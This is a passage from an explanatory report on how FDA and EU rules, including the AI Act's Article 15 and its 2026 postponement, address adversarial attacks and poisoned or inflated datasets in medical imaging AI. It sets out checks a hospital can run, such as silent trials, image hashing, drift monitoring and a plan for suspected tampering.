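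Section 524B covers devices with software that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets internet connectivity broadly, so even a USB port can count. The manufacturer must submit a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after sale and a list of the device's software components. It must also maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security. The FDA recommends submitting a threat analysis, a risk assessment and test reports as evidence. These include reports on penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into the product, that state how long the testers tried and how independent they were of the developers.

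The guidance deals well with interception. It advises manufacturers to assume that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter data on it, as Mirsky's team did with a CT scan of a dummy. It recommends cryptographic checks on incoming data, but warns that these "do not verify data validity". A photograph that a dishonest clinic altered before sending would pass these checks.

The guidance also recommends "robustness" testing, which here means testing with malformed and unexpected inputs. Fuzz testing, for example, feeds a program broken or random data to see whether it crashes. An adversarial X-ray is a valid file with ordinary pixel values, so the software would process it without crashing and give the wrong diagnosis.

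Another FDA recommendation fits AI poorly. It lists algorithm changes as unlikely to affect cybersecurity if the software's structure and connections stay the same, so the manufacturer can submit less security evidence for them. But retraining alone can greatly change how a model responds to attack, as Mouton's team showed with adversarial training.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices comes closer to covering these attacks. Its cybersecurity section names data poisoning and model evasion, along with leakage, overfitting and performance drift, according to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that finishing the guidance was among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months. The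 FDA does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

### The European Union

Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs a diagnosis generally needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that national authorities appoint to assess products. The manufacturer supplies clinical evidence, a risk analysis and the results of its software tests. It must follow the state of the art in software development, including information security, and specify protection against unauthorised access. The regulation does not mention adversarial examples, but a notified body could interpret "state of the art" to include tests against them.

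Article 15 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, manufacturers must take measures against data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. Other parts of the Act require them to document where their data came from, how they measured robustness and what their tests found. The Act does not specify which attacks to test, what perturbation budget to use or what accuracy is acceptable.

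The EU postponed these duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The delay covers Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and so includes Article 15, which is in section 2. For medical devices, the deadline moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

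The European Parliament says the delay gives time to prepare the necessary standards and support measures. Those standards may eventually give manufacturers a more specific test. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* reports that the European Commission can now limit the Act's requirements where other product laws already contain similar duties for AI, so part of the Act might still not apply to medical devices.

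The Act also largely exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. In 2030, a hospital could therefore still be using a model that never had to meet Article 15.

### Would these rules catch an enhanced dataset?

Device regulators do not normally review a research dataset until a company uses it to support a product, so a laboratory could publish an enhanced dataset, and other researchers could build on it for years, without involving a regulator.

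If a company trained a product on the dataset, the source of its test data would matter a lot. According to McDermott's *FDA Reveals AI Development Cheat Sheet via Draft Guidances*, the draft advises manufacturers to explain how they cleaned, processed and controlled their data, and how independent the test data are from the data used to develop the model.

Independent test data can mean data from different people or data from a different source. If a company holds back part of an enhanced dataset for testing, nobody appears in both the training and test data, but the measured accuracy is still falsely high. Test data from another hospital would probably reveal this. The AI Act defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation, but the definition does not require the data to come from another hospital.

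Under the AI Act, notified bodies will be able to obtain full access to the training and test data where necessary for their assessment, and to demand further tests or run their own. As a last resort, they will be able to examine the trained model and its parameters, which would also let them run a white-box attack. In the United States, FDA inspectors can examine records from clinical studies that support an application.

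Someone with access can detect an enhancement only by recomputing the data from the original scans. Neither Article 15 nor the FDA's cybersecurity guidance requires this.

The AI Act also leaves a gap in how it describes attackers. Article 15 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties, a description that does not fit a manufacturer enhancing its own data. Submitting false evidence would break other rules, but a reviewer would first need a reason to suspect the evidence.

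### What a hospital can check

A hospital can close some of these gaps itself. The next table matches five checks to the failures they address.

| Check | Failure it addresses | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions for the supplier | Poorly tested models, and test data from the same source as the training data | Indirect: experiments show which design choices matter, but not whether asking about them prevents harm |
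| Trial on local patients | Enhanced data, leakage, and models that do not suit the hospital's patients or scanners | Good for ordinary failures; untested on a product built from enhanced data |
| Integrity checks on images | Changes between the scanner and the model | Strong for detecting a changed file |
| Monitoring | Accuracy that falls after the model enters use | Sound statistics for large changes; little help against rare attacks |
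| Plan for suspected tampering | Continued use of a compromised system, and lost evidence | General experience with cyberattacks; none with gradient attacks on clinical models |

The trial on local patients should come first, because it can expose the widest range of failures without anyone having to know the cause.

#### Questions for the supplier

The FDA suggests that manufacturers give buyers a list of software components, a list of network connections, a description of the security logs and the date when security support will end. A hospital can ask for more before it signs a contract:

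- **Which attacks did you try, at what perturbation budget, and did any of them take your defences into account?** A supplier that tried only the fast gradient sign method could have missed a serious weakness, as happened with the skin model in Ma's experiments.
- **Did you start from a public network?** If so, an outsider may be able to build a better substitute. The list of software components may not answer this, because a trained network's weights are not necessarily on it.
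- **Who collected and processed the test data?** The hospital should also ask whether an independent reviewer may compare a sample with the original scans.
- **Can a user submit the same image many times and see exact probabilities?** This would help an attacker estimate the gradient.
- **When will the model change?** The FDA can approve certain future updates in advance, under the arrangement in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The hospital should ask for notice of each update, so that it can repeat its own tests.

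Most hospitals could not easily check the answer to the first question. Eniolade argues that clinical teams usually lack the statistical skill, software or time for a formal security audit. The AI agents in his experiment did such audits cheaply, but they had the model file, which a supplier may refuse to share. If so, a contract could let an outside tester examine the model on the supplier's premises.

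#### A trial on the hospital's own patients

In a silent trial, the model analyzes each new scan but doctors do not see its answer, so a bad model cannot harm anyone. The hospital later compares the answers with its own independent diagnoses. The trial should include every eligible patient in order of arrival, because a hand-picked set can leave out poor scans and difficult cases. The supplier should not process the images or learn the diagnoses before the model has produced its answers.

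A hospital needs only twenty sick patients to expose a test that works no better than a coin toss, but it needs more to detect a smaller exaggeration. Suppose the supplier claims a sensitivity of 95% and the true figure is 85%. The hospital could run the model on 50 patients with the disease and reject the claim if it misses six or more. This rule would reject a true claim in about 4% of trials and the false one in about 78%. If 5% of patients have the disease, the hospital would need about 1,000 consecutive patients to find 50 who have it.

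The trial should expose most enhanced datasets, but it would provide almost no evidence about evasion attacks, since its images are presumably all genuine. A model could pass with 95% sensitivity and still misclassify every image that an attacker altered.

#### Stored images and the network

To detect those alterations, the hospital can record a hash of each image at the scanner and check it again just before the model reads the file. It should also encrypt images in transit. The FDA warns that an older kind of check, the cyclic redundancy check, detects accidental errors but does not protect against deliberate changes.

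As with research data, the hospital also needs the original file and a record of legitimate changes. It will have no scanner record for images from an outside clinic unless the clinic supplies a hash that the hospital can trust.

#### Monitoring after the trial

A model that passed its trial may do worse after the hospital buys a new scanner, begins treating different patients or installs an update. This is called drift. The simplest warning sign is a change in how often the model flags disease. If it normally flags 10% of 1,000 scans a week, the weekly count will vary by chance but almost always fall between about 72 and 128. If a new scanner raised the rate to 15%, the model would flag about 150 scans in the first week.

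The hospital should count separately for each scanner and referring clinic, since a problem at one could be hidden in the total. It also needs to follow up some patients with negative results, since a bad model can go undetected by counts alone. These counts would also not reveal an attacker who altered ten scans in a year.

EU hospitals will have to monitor high-risk AI systems once the AI Act's duties apply to medical devices. They will also have to keep any automatic logs they control from these systems for at least six months.

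#### If someone suspects tampering

The hospital should decide in advance who can switch the model off and how radiologists will work without it. Before anyone reinstalls software, staff should preserve the original images, the model's input files and outputs, and the security logs. The FDA recommends storing these logs securely outside the device, where an attacker who controls it cannot easily erase them.

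Stopping the model protects future patients, but earlier ones may already have a wrong diagnosis. Radiologists should reread scans that took the same route through the network, starting with those where the model's answer changed a patient's treatment or caused a delay. The hospital should tell the supplier, which may know of similar cases elsewhere. In the United States, hospitals must also report any death or serious injury that a device may have caused to the manufacturer, and must report deaths to the FDA as well.

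### Should approval depend on a robustness test?

A manufacturer is better placed than a hospital to test a model against attacks, because it has the parameters and can share one result with every buyer. Eniolade says hospitals now use clinical models without formal adversarial testing. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for robustness testing and incident disclosure. It covers attacks that fool a model by changing a single pixel, which attackers usually find by trial and error instead of gradients.

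The FDA considers it impossible to estimate the likelihood of a security failure from past incidents, so it asks manufacturers to judge how easily someone could exploit a weakness. It adds that if a penetration tester can exploit a weakness today, attackers will probably be able to exploit it more easily as the device ages. By that reasoning, regulators should act before a patient is injured, even though no attacks are known.

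Manufacturers would probably use adversarial training to reach a required minimum score, so opponents of such a requirement can point to the accuracy this training loses on ordinary images. Raff's argument about rare attacks therefore applies more strongly to a required minimum score than to a test whose results the manufacturer only reports.

A pass mark would also be hard to choose. Morshed and colleagues found that studies of one-pixel attacks relied too much on simple benchmarks and measured success inconsistently. Eniolade's audit combines four measures into one score, but he does not independently validate the weights or thresholds. One measure covers privacy and another covers how well the model's probabilities match real outcomes, so good results on those could partly hide a weakness to manipulated images. A fixed test would also reward defences that only hide the gradient from the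 attack the regulator had chosen.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could slow patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The comments do not specifically address robustness tests, and running standard attacks on a finished model should take far less time than a clinical study.

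The FDA is considering accepting more uncertainty before it approves these devices in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). That could work for drift, which affects many patients and so shows up in monitoring data. But monitoring is a poor substitute for testing against deliberate attacks, because a few altered scans would go unnoticed among thousands of genuine ones.

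Requiring a test is easier to justify than requiring a minimum score. Regulators could require manufacturers to report accuracy under several strong attacks, including adaptive ones, at more than one perturbation size, and let buyers weigh the results against accuracy on ordinary images. A minimum score makes more sense for models that are used without a radiologist or used to determine whether an insurer pays, once researchers have agreed on a reliable test.

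The FDA can set binding requirements, called special controls, for one type of device at a time. On 30 November 2026 it published special controls for software that analyses images from a capsule camera that patients swallow. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists algorithm failure and false positives among the risks these controls address. The agency could also use special controls to require attack tests for the types of model where manipulation would be most profitable or hardest for a doctor to notice.
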